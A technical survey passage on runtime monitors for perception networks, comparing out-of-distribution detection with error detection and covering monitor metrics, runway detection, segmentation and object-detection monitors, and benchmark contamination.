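The argument rests on the idea of model scope, the set of inputs on which a particular network is correct. If f(x) is the network's answer to an input x and Ω(x) is the right answer, the model scope is

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

An out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor should accept every input inside this set and reject every input outside it. The set is specific to one network, because a second network trained on the same data makes different mistakes, which changes D_f but not the set of familiar inputs. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) similarly proposed, in the same year, rejecting the images on which the network's prediction differs from the label a human would give.

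A perfect OOD detector and a perfect OMS monitor give different results in two situations. The OOD detector rejects correct predictions on unfamiliar inputs and accepts wrong predictions on familiar ones.

Guérin and colleagues also object that there is no clear boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Their ResNet-34 classified 93.7% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. When they brightened the images by factors of 2, 3 and 4, its accuracy fell to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. Anyone testing an OOD detector on these images has to choose one of these levels as the boundary. If they choose a factor of 2, a perfect detector rejects every image brightened by that much, even though the network classifies four in five of them correctly. Model scope needs no such boundary, because the network is either right or wrong on each image. Some ambiguity remains, since some of the brightest images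 are so washed out that their original labels may no longer apply.

### What a perfect detector misses

Guérin and colleagues tested how much the difference matters on the same 54 scenarios they had used for their box monitors. They paired each of three familiar datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN) with three sets of new classes, three of altered images and three of adversarial attacks, and ran each of the 27 pairings on a DenseNet and a ResNet.

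Before comparing real monitors, researchers simulated a perfect OOD detector by using the dataset labels to reject every unfamiliar image and accept every familiar one. They then measured its recall, the share of the network's errors that it rejected. In the 18 scenarios with new classes, the median recall was below 0.93, so in at least half of them the detector let through more than 7% of the errors. Recall was lower still on altered images and attacks. Precision, the share of rejected images that the network had got wrong, was 1 for new classes because the network can't classify them correctly, but it was much lower for altered images and attacks.

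These results follow from simple arithmetic. If a test contains n_u unfamiliar images with error rate e_u and n_f familiar ones with error rate e_f, a perfect OOD detector has

recall = n_u e_u / (n_u e_u + n_f e_f) and precision = e_u

The ResNet-34 makes 63 errors on 1,000 familiar images. If the other 1,000 images show new classes, the detector catches 1,000 of 1,063 errors, or 94%. If they are familiar images brightened by a factor of 3, it catches 448 of 511 errors, or 88%. More than half of its rejections are then needless, because the network classified those images correctly.

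The formula also shows that recall depends heavily on the mix of images. If only one image in 1,000 shows a new class, the same network makes about 63 errors on familiar images for each error on an unfamiliar one, and the perfect detector catches less than 2% of all errors. With the same mix, it would catch about 91% if the network erred on only one familiar image in 10,000. The recall of 0.93 is therefore a poor guide to the recall on any particular road or runway. OOD detection can be a good substitute for error detection only if the network almost never fails on familiar inputs.

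### Why the two tests rank monitors differently

Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors: maximum softmax probability, energy, each of these with ReAct's clipping, Mahalanobis distance and boxes. They set each adjustable threshold to the value with the best F1. The box monitor clearly had the highest recall on errors, but not on unfamiliar images. The benefit of clipping was also clearest when they scored the monitors on detecting errors.

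In a hypothetical example, a network makes wrong predictions on 60 of 1,000 familiar images and 400 of 1,000 blurred ones. One monitor measures blur, and another uses the network's output.

| Images | Blur monitor rejects | Output monitor rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 940 familiar, network right | 19 | 25 |
| 60 familiar, network wrong | 1 | 50 |
| 600 blurred, network right | 540 | 25 |
| 400 blurred, network wrong | 360 | 350 |

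The blur monitor does much better in an OOD test, where it flags 900 of the 1,000 blurred images and the output monitor flags 375. In an error test, the output monitor does better because it catches 400 of the 460 errors and rejects only 50 correct predictions, while the blur monitor catches 361 errors and rejects 559 correct predictions. Fifty of the errors the output monitor catches are on familiar images, and the OOD test counts these as false alarms, as it does every rejected familiar image.

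Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, worked out what the best possible monitor would do if someone knew all the distributions. Let r(x) be the expected loss from the network's answer if x is a familiar input, and g(x) = p_O(x)/p_I(x) the ratio of the probability of x among unfamiliar inputs to its probability among familiar ones. If π is the share of unfamiliar inputs and L is the extra loss from answering one instead of rejecting it, the best anomaly score is

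s(x) = r(x) + L · π/(1 − π) · g(x)

and the monitor should reject x when this exceeds the loss from rejecting a familiar input. Suppose that loss is 0.1, L is 1 and one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar. An image with r = 0.02 and g = 10 scores 0.03, so the monitor accepts it. With g = 1,000 it scores 1.02, and the monitor rejects it. An image with r = 0.15 gets rejected however familiar it looks.

An OOD test rewards only g, while a test of errors on familiar images rewards only r. In a synthetic example, Franc and colleagues found that g alone had an AUROC of 0.88 for detecting unfamiliar inputs, compared with 0.76 for r alone. On another common measure, which also counts whether the network classifies the accepted familiar inputs correctly, r scored 0.86 and g scored 0.82. They then required the monitor to accept at least 70% of familiar inputs and at most 20% of unfamiliar ones, which no threshold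 on r could achieve. The network misclassified 15.7% of the accepted familiar inputs when the monitor used g alone, and 13.3% when it used the best combination of g and r.

A real monitor has to estimate both quantities, and g is hard to estimate when nobody knows what the unfamiliar inputs will be. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) used existing scores to test a monitor that accepts a prediction only if an OOD score and a separate confidence score both pass their thresholds. Using an OOD score alongside maximum softmax probability helped when the unfamiliar images were very different from the training data, but made little difference when they were similar.

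### A broader test of failure detection

The comparison by Guérin and colleagues covered only small images and a few kinds of shift. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022), Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues trained networks on six datasets, including wildlife photographs and microscope images of tissue. The shifts they tested included corrupted images, new classes and new sub-classes, such as an unfamiliar breed of ape for a network that separates apes from bears. They measured the area under the risk-coverage curve, which is the risk averaged over all levels of coverage.

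Maximum softmax probability, with or without Monte Carlo dropout, was the best or nearly the best score on familiar images and on every shift except new classes. OOD scores such as Mahalanobis distance did best on new classes that looked completely different from the old ones, but mostly lost that advantage when the new classes resembled the old ones. For a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100, the average error rate on new sub-classes was 7.0% with maximum softmax probability and 15.8% with Mahalanobis distance. On unfamiliar images from a small version of ImageNet, the rates were 25.5% and 22.2%, respectively. A later paper, *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026), cites more recent studies as confirming that methods optimised for OOD detection generally do worse at detecting failures.

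Rounding can hide how good the softmax score is, because very confident predictions all round to exactly 1 and the monitor can no longer rank them. On CIFAR-10, Jaeger and colleagues raised the transformer's AUROC for separating errors from correct predictions from 0.86 to 0.95 by computing softmax with 64-bit instead of 32-bit numbers. Comparisons that use 32-bit softmax may make other scores look better than they are.

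For new classes, though, they left the network's errors on familiar images out of the error test, because counting those errors would have drawn attention away from the new classes. So even these critics of OOD tests kept a separate test for objects the network has never learned.

### The case for detecting unfamiliar inputs

New classes are the strongest reason to keep OOD detection. A network without a class for animals will misclassify a tiger whatever it outputs, so a monitor that detects the tiger as new doesn't need to estimate the network's accuracy. Knowing the cause also helps the system choose a fallback. Ferreira and colleagues note that a backup sensor may help when a camera is noisy, but the response to a new class shouldn't rely on getting a better estimate of the right answer. A monitor that predicts only that the network is probably wrong can't distinguish these two cases.

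Testing a monitor against the network's errors also requires labels. Guérin and colleagues reply that this is no obstacle because the usual datasets have them, but a team using its own recordings may not. If the team has filmed a month of snow, it can immediately check how often the monitor flags the new frames. To count the network's errors, someone first has to mark every pedestrian.

A correct prediction on an unfamiliar input may also be luck. At a brightness factor of 3, the ResNet-34 was right on 55.2% of images. An error test counts each rejection of a correct prediction as needless, but an engineer with no evidence that the network is reliable in such light might prefer to reject every prediction. This objection to the error test is weaker at a factor of 2, where the network was right on four out of five images. The objection is also about the network's reliability under given conditions,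 which engineers can establish only by counting its errors.

The two kinds of test can use the same data. Ferreira and colleagues agree that errors are the right measure, but note that a monitor may catch errors well under one threat and badly under another. They want the test to include every threat from the safety analysis, including new classes and bad weather. An error test on familiar images alone would miss most of what can go wrong on a road.

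### Whether the scores measure unfamiliarity

Guérin and colleagues criticise the goal of OOD detection. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that the usual methods are also unsuited to that goal. A feature monitor measures how far an input's features are from those seen in training, and an output monitor measures how evenly the network's output is spread across its known classes. Neither estimates the probability that the input comes from a different distribution.

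A ResNet-18 was trained to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, then shown dogs. Its training didn't require it to learn what separates a dog from a cat, so the features of the two almost completely overlapped, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.54. Judging the monitor by whether it catches wrong predictions, rather than unfamiliar inputs, wouldn't improve its result, because the network misclassifies every dog.

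Output monitors have a different problem with ImageNet photographs that show objects from several classes. The network is less confident because more than one label fits, even though the images are familiar. The AUROC for separating them from unfamiliar images was only about 0.6. The monitors may score better when tested on detecting errors, since a network that gives two labels similar scores is also more likely to choose the one the test counts as wrong.

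To find out how much information the features contain, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on features from both familiar and unfamiliar images, which a real monitor could not do. Even with a very large transformer pretrained on images from across the internet, this classifier's AUROC stayed below 0.95 on a difficult set of new classes. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible, though a non-linear classifier might reduce it. Real monitors did considerably worse. Restricting the Mahalanobis distance to the most useful directions in feature space raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average, but finding those directions required examples of the unfamiliar images, and the directions that helped with one unfamiliar set made detection worse on others.

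Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, responds that faulty benchmarks cause some apparent failures. One test of a document classifier treated memos as unfamiliar, although the network had learned that class and the detector's fitting data included memos. The detector's AUROC was 0.326, worse than guessing. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 0.911. An automatic check for this mistake flagged only one of 24 standard pairs of datasets, and Balachandran attributes that warning to the pair's difficulty, not to a fault in it. The mistake is therefore unlikely to explain the results of Li and colleagues. Across 19 corrected tests, Balachandran found the same gap as they did. A classifier with access to labels could separate the unfamiliar inputs with an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector without labels did as well.

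Li and colleagues also warn against sacrificing robustness for detection. Training a network to be uncertain about outliers improved its detection of most new classes, but lowered its accuracy on images with covariate shift by more than 10%. Like Guérin and colleagues, they prefer a network that handles foggy images to a monitor that rejects them.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

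Recall and precision treat every error alike and ignore what the system does next. The four researchers behind the model-scope argument addressed this in a companion paper, *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022). They give each situation a score S for safety and a score M for progress on the mission, then compare the network alone, the network with its monitor, and an imaginary network that is always right:

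- safety gain = average of S(with monitor) − S(network alone)
- residual hazard = average of S(perfect network) − S(with monitor)
- availability cost = average of M(network alone) − M(with monitor)

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the total hazard of the network alone, which the monitor can't change. In the simplest version, S is 0 when the monitor accepts a wrong prediction and 1 otherwise, and M is 0 when it rejects a correct one and 1 otherwise. Safety gain is then the share of all images on which the network is wrong and the monitor rejects its prediction. Residual hazard is the share on which the network is wrong and the monitor accepts, and availability cost is the share on which the network is right and the monitor rejects.

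Guerin and colleagues used this version to compare two monitors on CIFAR-10 images with altered lighting. The monitors differed only in that one read features from the classifier and the other from a separate autoencoder. Although the autoencoder had no information about the classifier's mistakes, its monitor had the higher safety gain, 0.184 against 0.074. It also had about twice the availability cost, 0.304 against 0.154. Of the images it rejected, the classifier had misclassified 38%, compared with 32% for the other monitor.

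The full definitions can make a monitor look much worse. In 53 driving-simulator runs, a pedestrian stepped out between parked cars while the researchers disturbed the camera image in various ways. The monitor stopped the car when contrast dropped or when a detected object appeared implausibly suddenly. Measured by detection errors, it caught about three quarters of the hazard at an availability cost of 0.065, but measured by accidents, it prevented only half at an availability cost of 0.8. The second availability cost was so high because a single needless alarm ended the drive, so even a low error rate per frame meant losing most of the journey.

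In another test, a monitor could veto candidate sites for a drone's emergency landing. It removed about 80% of the hazard when the researchers scored each candidate separately, but only a third when they scored the site the drone chose. Vetoing a good site could leave the drone with no option except opening its parachute wherever it was. Wrong predictions are therefore only a proxy for accidents, though a closer one than unfamiliar inputs. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) has since applied the same three measures to a driving monitor.

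### Three monitors in series

In 2026, Dario and colleagues used the simple version of these measures to test three monitors on runway detection. Their network, a small version of the object detector YOLOv5, draws a box around the runway in images from an approaching aircraft. They trained it on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. They counted an image as wrong if the network missed the runway or drew a false box. A box was correct only if its IoU with the true box was at least 0.7, stricter than the usual 0.5.

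The monitors worked in series, so the system used a prediction only if all three accepted it:

1. The ODD monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude. For example, the aircraft had to be within 3 nautical miles of the runway and roll by no more than 10 degrees.
2. The input monitor checked brightness and the other three image properties used on the drone.
3. The feature monitor ran after the network and compared the features of each detection with boxes fitted to correct detections.

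Adding a monitor in series can only lower the residual hazard and raise the availability cost, because it can reject more images but can't restore those already rejected. The last two columns of the table follow from the published figures.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 100% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 79.5% | 19.6% |
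| Input | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 80.9% | 19.9% |
| Feature | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 89.4% | 18.1% |
| ODD and feature | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 72.3% | 17.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 59.2% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors cut the share of images with uncaught errors from 20.2% to 10.5%, but they also rejected correct predictions on 31.1% of all images. The network was still wrong on 17.7% of the images they accepted, only slightly less than the 20.2% with no monitor. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have lowered the share with uncaught errors by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 9.7 for the monitors, so most of the reduction came from using fewer predictions rather than from detecting wrong ones.

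Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other because the combined gain is close to the sum of the separate gains. For all three monitors, however, the separate gains add up to 12.7 points, while the combined gain is 9.7. If the monitors caught errors independently, the combined gain would be about 10.2 points. The result is consistent with three weak monitors whose catches are unrelated, and doesn't show that each catches errors the others tend to miss. Only the feature monitor was clearly better than chance by itself. Of the predictions it rejected, 38% were errors, compared with 22% for the ODD monitor and 21% for the input monitor.

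The availability cost may penalize the ODD monitor too heavily, because the monitor rejects images from positions where the designers never intended the system to work, and rejecting a correct prediction there still counts as a loss.

### Corrupted images

The ranking changed when Dario and colleagues added noise, fog, blur or extra brightness to the test images, each at three levels of severity. They did not change the position data, so the ODD monitor could not respond to these alterations. The table shows five of the 15 cases, and every figure is a share of all images.

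| Corruption | Network wrong | Input monitor: errors / correct predictions rejected | Feature monitor: errors / correct predictions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild fog | 24.2% | 8.9% / 31.1% | 5.0% / 7.6% |
| Severe fog | 29.3% | 28.1% / 66.6% | 8.0% / 9.0% |
| Mild noise | 31.9% | 31.9% / 67.9% | 3.9% / 11.4% |
| Severe noise | 81.6% | 81.6% / 18.4% | 4.7% / 8.5% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 6.0% / 13.4% | 6.2% / 10.8% |

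In most cases the input monitor caught far more errors, but in eight of the 15 it did so by rejecting more than 94% of the images. Such a high rejection rate is easy to defend under severe noise, where the network was right on fewer than one image in five. Under mild noise the network was right on two thirds of the images, and the monitor rejected nearly all of those too. The monitor barely responded to medium frosted blur, although the blur nearly doubled the network's error rate.

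The feature monitor caught only 6% of the errors under severe noise. Dario and colleagues explain that such monitors depend on the network and are affected by the same disturbances. The feature monitor also checks only the features of detections, so it probably has nothing to check when the network finds no runway.

These results don't contradict the 2022 argument about measurement, since the runway study, which Guérin co-authored, scores all its monitors by the network's errors. But the results do count against the further idea that a monitor needs access to the network to catch its errors. On heavily corrupted images, the monitor that had no access to the network caught many more errors, just as the autoencoder had on CIFAR-10. The extra detections came with a loss of availability, which the availability cost measures and recall does not.

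Dario and colleagues consider a high rejection rate on corrupted images acceptable because such images are rare. If 1% of images had mild noise, rejecting the correct predictions among them would affect only 0.7% of all images. But about 15% of all images would be ordinary ones that the input monitor rejected even though the network was right. Wider limits on brightness and the other properties could reduce these rejections, but the monitor would probably miss more errors in mild fog. The study did not test that trade-off. Dario and colleagues judge the availability they achieved too low for use in safety-critical systems.

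## From one label per image to pixels and objects

The runway network detects a single object, so the system loses only one prediction when the monitor rejects an image. A street scene contains dozens of objects, most of them familiar. Suppose a tiger walks past eight parked cars, and the network labels the cars correctly but labels the tiger as a person. A monitor that gives one verdict per image must accept or reject all nine labels together. If it accepts them, the error gets through, and if it rejects them, the system loses eight correct labels without identifying the wrong one.

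A score for the whole image may also respond more to the general look of the scene than to any object in it. In *Runtime Monitoring for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Object Detection Neural Networks*, Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2022) adapted their Gaussian monitor to PolyYolo, an object detector trained on Cityscapes. Unlike the original, this version ignores classes, because a pedestrian fills only a small part of the image and affects different neurons depending on where they stand. It accepts or rejects each image as a whole, with a threshold meant to reject about 5% of familiar images.

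The monitor rejected 3 or 6 of 100 new Cityscapes images, depending on the layer it read. It rejected all 100 images from each of two other driving datasets, KITTI and A2D2. KITTI also shows German streets with cars and pedestrians, so the monitor probably reacted to something all the KITTI images share, such as the camera. The test doesn't show whether PolyYolo failed on those images, or whether the monitor would detect one strange object in a Cityscapes street. Even mild noise made PolyYolo miss many objects, but the monitor rejected fewer than 10 of 100 images with that noise.

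### Scoring every pixel

A segmentation network produces a set of logits for each pixel, so a monitor can treat each pixel as a separate classification. It computes a score, such as maximum softmax probability or energy, from each pixel's logits or features, which gives a map of anomaly scores the same size as the image.

A pixel-level monitor makes one decision per pixel, or about 2.1 million for a Cityscapes image of 2048 by 1024 pixels. If it rejects 5% of familiar pixels, it raises about 105,000 false alarms in an ordinary scene. A tiger measuring 50 by 50 pixels covers 2,500, so even if the monitor detects the whole animal, false alarms outnumber correct ones by about 42 to 1.

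A car can't react to single pixels, so the monitor joins neighbouring rejected pixels into regions and evaluates each region, for example by its size and average score. The system can then ignore a region in the sky and slow down for one in its lane. In practice, false alarms form clusters large enough to survive a minimum region size of 500 pixels, which would remove nearly all of the 105,000 false alarms if they were scattered at random. This minimum would also remove an unknown object of 20 by 20 pixels.

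### Boundaries, distant areas and rare classes

Many false alarms occur at the boundary between two familiar objects. Many segmentation networks compute logits on a coarse grid and then interpolate them to a finer one. Suppose the logits for road and pavement are (8, 0) at one grid point and (0, 8) at the next. The network is 99.97% confident at both points, but halfway between them the interpolated logits are (4, 4), and each class gets 50%. The softmax score rises from almost 0 to 0.5. The energy score also rises, from −8.0 to −4.7, so switching to the energy score doesn't remove the problem.

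The outline of a car measuring 200 by 100 pixels is 600 pixels long, so a strip four pixels wide along it covers about 2,400 pixels. Twenty such objects produce 48,000 boundary pixels, or 2.3% of the image, which is nearly half of what a 5% false-alarm rate allows.

The farther away an object is, the larger the share of its pixels that lie near its boundary. At five times the distance, the same car measures 40 by 20 pixels, and the share of its pixels within two pixels of the edge rises from 6% to 28%. The remaining pixels also show less detail.

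Rare classes cause false alarms because the network has seen few examples of them. It tends to be less confident about them, and a feature monitor has less data for estimating what is normal. The overall false alarm rate can hide this. If a class makes up 0.2% of all familiar pixels, the monitor could reject every pixel of that class and add only 0.2 percentage points to the overall rate.

### Image-level scores on pixels

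In *Efficacy of Pixel-Level OOD Detection for Semantic Segmentation*, Angus, Czarnecki and Salay (2019) tested whether scores that work on whole images also work on pixels. They trained two networks, PSPNet and DeepLabV3+, on Cityscapes and adapted seven scores. Four were maximum softmax probability, ODIN without its pixel shift, Mahalanobis distance and the entropy of the softmax output. A fifth came from an extra output trained to predict the network's confidence. The last two measured how much predictions vary under Monte Carlo dropout. VarSum adds up the variances of the class probabilities, and mutual information subtracts the average entropy of the separate predictions from the entropy of their average.

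One test used SUN, a collection of scenes ranging from streets to conference rooms. The researchers counted a pixel as familiar if its label matched a Cityscapes class and unfamiliar otherwise, leaving out ambiguous labels such as "wall". The other test used Indian roads. The different buildings and roads there also raised the scores of familiar classes, so the researchers compared only cars (familiar) with auto-rickshaws (unfamiliar).

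Every score did much worse than in its original image-level tests, where AUROCs were around 0.95 or higher. The ranking changed too. The learned confidence score had done better than maximum softmax probability on whole images but did worse on pixels with PSPNet. VarSum was at or near the bottom on every dataset with DeepLabV3+. Mutual information was among the worst scores with PSPNet but the best with DeepLabV3+ on Indian roads. ODIN did well throughout, but the researchers gave it an advantage by tuning its temperature on unfamiliar images.

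Angus and colleagues think the learned confidence score mostly marked class boundaries because the network makes many of its mistakes there. They counted rejections at these boundaries as false alarms, but some would have been counted as correct in a test of how well the score detects wrong predictions.

Some scores also reduced segmentation accuracy or needed too much memory. Adding dropout layers lowered DeepLabV3+'s mean IoU on Cityscapes from 0.79 to 0.73. The Mahalanobis distance required shrinking PSPNet's features from 512 numbers per location to 32, and it couldn't be run on DeepLabV3+ for lack of memory.

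For driving, the individual failures are more worrying. Both networks misclassified one auto-rickshaw as a car, with entropy similar to that of the real cars around it. PSPNet labelled a flooded road as road, again with a low score, but the shaded side of an ordinary street and the far end of the road scored high. Standard image filters, meant to remove the boundary alarms, improved the results by only about 0.001.

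### Masks instead of separate pixels

Newer segmentation networks such as Mask2Former don't classify each pixel separately. They propose a set of masks, each covering part of the image, and assign class probabilities to each mask. If p_q(k) is the probability that mask q shows class k, and m_q(x) is how strongly the mask covers pixel x, on a scale from 0 to 1, the pixel's score for class k is

s_k(x) = Σ_q p_q(k) · m_q(x)

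Unlike softmax probabilities, these class scores don't have to add up to 1, so they can all be low for the same pixel. A monitor can use 1 − Σ_k s_k(x) as its anomaly score. Suppose a pixel on a tiger gets 0.05 coverage from a mask classified as person with probability 0.9, and 0.1 coverage from a mask classified as road with probability 0.95. The class scores are 0.045 and 0.095, so the anomaly score is 0.86. On the boundary between a road and a car, the two masks might each cover a pixel at 0.5. If both masks' class probabilities are near 1, the class scores add up to about 1 and the anomaly score is close to 0. The monitor can therefore distinguish a pixel on the boundary between two known classes from one that has low scores for both.

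The method depends on the network leaving the unknown object outside its masks. If the network draws a mask around the tiger and labels it "person" with 95% probability, the whole animal gets a low anomaly score.

### Scoring each detected object

An object detector draws a rectangular box around each object and gives it a class and a confidence. It typically starts with about 1,000 candidate boxes, discards those below a confidence threshold and usually removes duplicates (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, *FindMeIfYouCan*, 2025). A monitor then scores each remaining detection using its logits or features. *BAM* (2024) adapts the box monitor to object detection. Here "box" means a range of feature values, not the rectangle in the image. Feature scores don't suit every detector. Montoya and colleagues tested only output scores on YOLOv8 because they found no features they could tie to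 a single detection.

False alarms also accumulate across the objects in a frame. If each frame contains 20 familiar objects and the monitor rejects each one independently with 5% probability, 64% of frames will have at least one false alarm.

False alarms are also more common for some detections than for others. Lee, Park and Kang (2026), in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, grouped detections by their size and by whether they touched the image border. They measured the distance between each detection's features and those of the known classes, and set one threshold to reject 5% of familiar detections. On BDD100K, a large set of images from car cameras, the false alarm rate was 0% in some groups and 36.6% in others. Small detections and those at the border had the highest rates, much as distant objects do in segmentation.

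A single threshold for all object sizes also misses some unknown objects. In an example by Lee and colleagues, familiar objects have an average distance of 10 if they are small and 0 if they are large, and unknown objects lie 2 farther out than familiar ones of the same size. A large unknown object at 2 then looks more familiar than a small familiar one at 10. The AUROC is 0.71 when all sizes are ranked together and 0.92 when each size is ranked separately.

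The PLUM monitor therefore compares each detection only with familiar detections of similar size and border contact. It takes features from the last layer before the parts of the detector that serve only the known classes, because those later parts need not preserve what makes an unknown object different. On BDD100K, PLUM kept the false alarm rate between 2.6% and 5.8% in every group. With COCO photographs as the unfamiliar set, its miss rate was 24.4%, compared with 42.5% for nearest neighbours and 60.0% for energy.

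To check whether PLUM was responding to objects or to the style of the photographs, Lee and colleagues also scored background patches with no detected object. An AUROC of 0.5 would mean that the patch scores separated the two datasets no better than chance. The AUROC was within 0.06 of that value for three of the four dataset pairs but reached 0.735 for the fourth, so part of PLUM's success on that pair came from differences between the image collections.

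### Known objects in the unfamiliar test set

PLUM's results come from the standard benchmark for this task. Its familiar images come from BDD100K or from PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs with 20 labelled classes. Its unfamiliar images are selections from COCO and OpenImages. The benchmark assumes that these contain no object of a known class, so every detection in them counts as one the monitor should reject.

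Wu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection*, found that about 13% of the objects detected in the benchmark's "unfamiliar" images belonged to known classes. The benchmark wrongly assumes that none do, so if the detector correctly finds a car in one of these images and the monitor correctly accepts it, the benchmark records a miss.

The effect is easy to estimate. If a monitor misses a share m of the truly unknown objects and accepts 95% of the known ones, the benchmark reports a miss rate of

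0.87m + 0.13 × 0.95

A true miss rate of 40% appears as 47%, and a perfect monitor appears to miss 12%, so the mistake inflates the measured miss rate more for good monitors than for bad ones.

Wu and colleagues also found the opposite mistake, unknown objects such as penguins and camels in the familiar images. Suppose engineers set the threshold so that the monitor rejects 50 of 1,000 supposedly familiar detections. If 20 of the 1,000 are penguins and camels with very high scores, they account for 20 of the 50 rejections, so the threshold ends up too high and the monitor accepts more unknown objects. In one test, removing such images lowered *BAM*'s miss rate from 53.1% to 44.8% and that of nearest neighbours from 53.8% to 44.7%. The energy score's miss rate stayed at 93%, so bad data doesn't explain every poor result.

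Montoya and colleagues independently found people in the unfamiliar images, as well as dining tables where annotators had labelled only the cutlery, glasses and food. Image classification has the same problem. *In or Out?* (2023) reports that test sets for ImageNet detectors contain ImageNet objects, so benchmarks count correct decisions on them as errors. It offers a replacement set of 5,879 individually checked images, on which many detectors barely outperformed maximum softmax probability.

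### Objects without a box

Contamination makes monitors look worse than they are, but the benchmark has a larger flaw that makes them look better. If the detector draws no box around an object, the monitor has nothing to score, so the miss doesn't affect the AUROC or the miss rate. Suppose a detector draws boxes around 30 of 100 unknown objects and the monitor rejects 27 of them. The monitor's miss rate is 10%, although the whole system missed 73 objects, 70 because the detector drew no box and 3 because the monitor accepted them as something else.

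Such omissions are common because detectors learn to treat everything outside their classes as background. Montoya and colleagues ran Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, on the benchmark's unfamiliar images. It drew no box in 27% to 59% of the images, depending on the datasets.

They then removed the contaminated images, added new ones and measured the share of labelled unknown objects that the detector and monitor found together. For objects that resembled the known classes, such as a zebra when the detector was trained on horses, the average was about 14%. For the least similar objects, it was about 3% with output scores and 9% with feature scores. The detector produced no box for most of these objects, although the least similar inputs are usually the easiest to detect in image classification. The AUROC barely reflected these misses. A lower confidence threshold would give the monitor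 more boxes to examine, but also more boxes that contain no object.

This gap casts doubt on a remedy that Wu and colleagues propose. They fine-tuned detectors to treat objects resembling the known classes as background, using about 2,000 images of such objects. A YOLO detector trained on BDD100K originally drew 708 boxes on a set of images with unknown objects. A nearest-neighbour monitor reduced the number to 297, fine-tuning alone to 145, and both together to 78. Accuracy on known objects fell by only about one percentage point.

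Wu and colleagues count every box that disappears after fine-tuning as an error avoided. That makes sense if the box surrounds a harmless patch of wall. But if the detector labels a tiger in the road "person", a car would probably brake for it, and after fine-tuning the detector may not draw a box there at all. A monitor could have rejected the label and kept the box as an unknown obstacle.

Segmentation avoids this gap because every pixel gets a score, even when the network misses the object. In one image from Angus and colleagues, the network labelled two storage crates almost entirely as road, but maximum softmax probability clearly marked them as unfamiliar.

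### Finding missed objects

A monitor can also use the detector's internal activity to flag probable false negatives, meaning objects the detector has missed. It can do this without a box, because the activity exists whether or not the detector draws one. Schotschneider and colleagues describe one such monitor, by Yatbaz and others, which reads several layers of two laser-based 3D detectors, PointPillars and CenterPoint.

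Other checks use only the detector's boxes. *Monitoring Object Detection Abnormalities via Data-Label and Post-Algorithm Abstractions* (2021) divides the image into areas and records attributes, such as size, of the labelled training objects in each area. At runtime, the monitor raises an alarm if a detected object has a size or position that never occurred in training. This could catch a car-sized box in the sky, but it might also flag a real car on a steep hill if the training roads were flat.

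The same monitor compares successive frames. If a pedestrian appears in one frame, vanishes in the next and then returns, the detector has probably lost a real object. A label that flips from "car" to "person" and back is also suspect. Yan, Li and colleagues developed these spatial and temporal checks further in *Runtime Monitoring Abnormalities in Object Detection With Spatial and Temporal Abstractions*. Another tool, PerceMon, lets engineers write such rules in a formal language, but Cheng and colleagues report that it slows rapidly as the number of objects grows.

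At 10 frames per second, waiting for three frames to compare takes 0.3 seconds, in which a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels about 4 metres. The check also works only if the detector finds the object at least once. If the detector treats a crate as background in every frame, the check finds no inconsistency. A second sensor could expose that error, for example a laser scanner that registers an obstacle where the camera's detector has drawn no box.

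## From small images to large camera images

A Cityscapes image holds 6.3 million values, 2,048 times as many as the 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image. Researchers have tested many monitors only on small images. Schotschneider and colleagues list the test data for 16 monitors, eight of which ran on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 values per image. Henriksson warns that results on such images do not transfer directly to realistic uses.

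### Differences other than size

A CIFAR image shows one object that fills most of the frame. In a Cityscapes image, a tiger of 50 by 50 pixels covers 0.12% of the frame and appears among dozens of familiar objects. If the system shrinks the image to 224 × 224 pixels, the usual input size for networks trained on ImageNet, the tiger measures about 5 by 11 pixels. At full resolution the tiger stays visible, but the monitor must score two million pixels, including the boundaries and distant areas that cause false alarms.

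The number of classes doesn't necessarily increase with image size. CIFAR-10 has 10 classes, ImageNet has 1,000 and the Cityscapes benchmark of street images has 19. A score that performs poorly on ImageNet because of its many classes could therefore perform better on street images. The task also changes, from one label per image to one label per pixel or object.

Driving datasets also differ in ways unrelated to unknown objects, such as camera height, camera angle and labeling rules. If one dataset labels cobbled streets as "road" and another gives them their own class, predicting "road" for a cobbled street is correct under the first dataset's rules but wrong under the second's.

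### From CIFAR to ImageNet

Unfamiliar images can be hard to detect even when they are small. In a 2019 test that Henriksson describes, a monitor distinguished CIFAR-10 photographs from Tiny ImageNet, a set of shrunken ImageNet photographs, with an AUROC of 0.857. This means that if one photograph were drawn at random from each set, the monitor would rate the familiar CIFAR-10 photograph as more suspect about one time in seven. This may be partly because some Tiny ImageNet photographs show CIFAR-10 classes.

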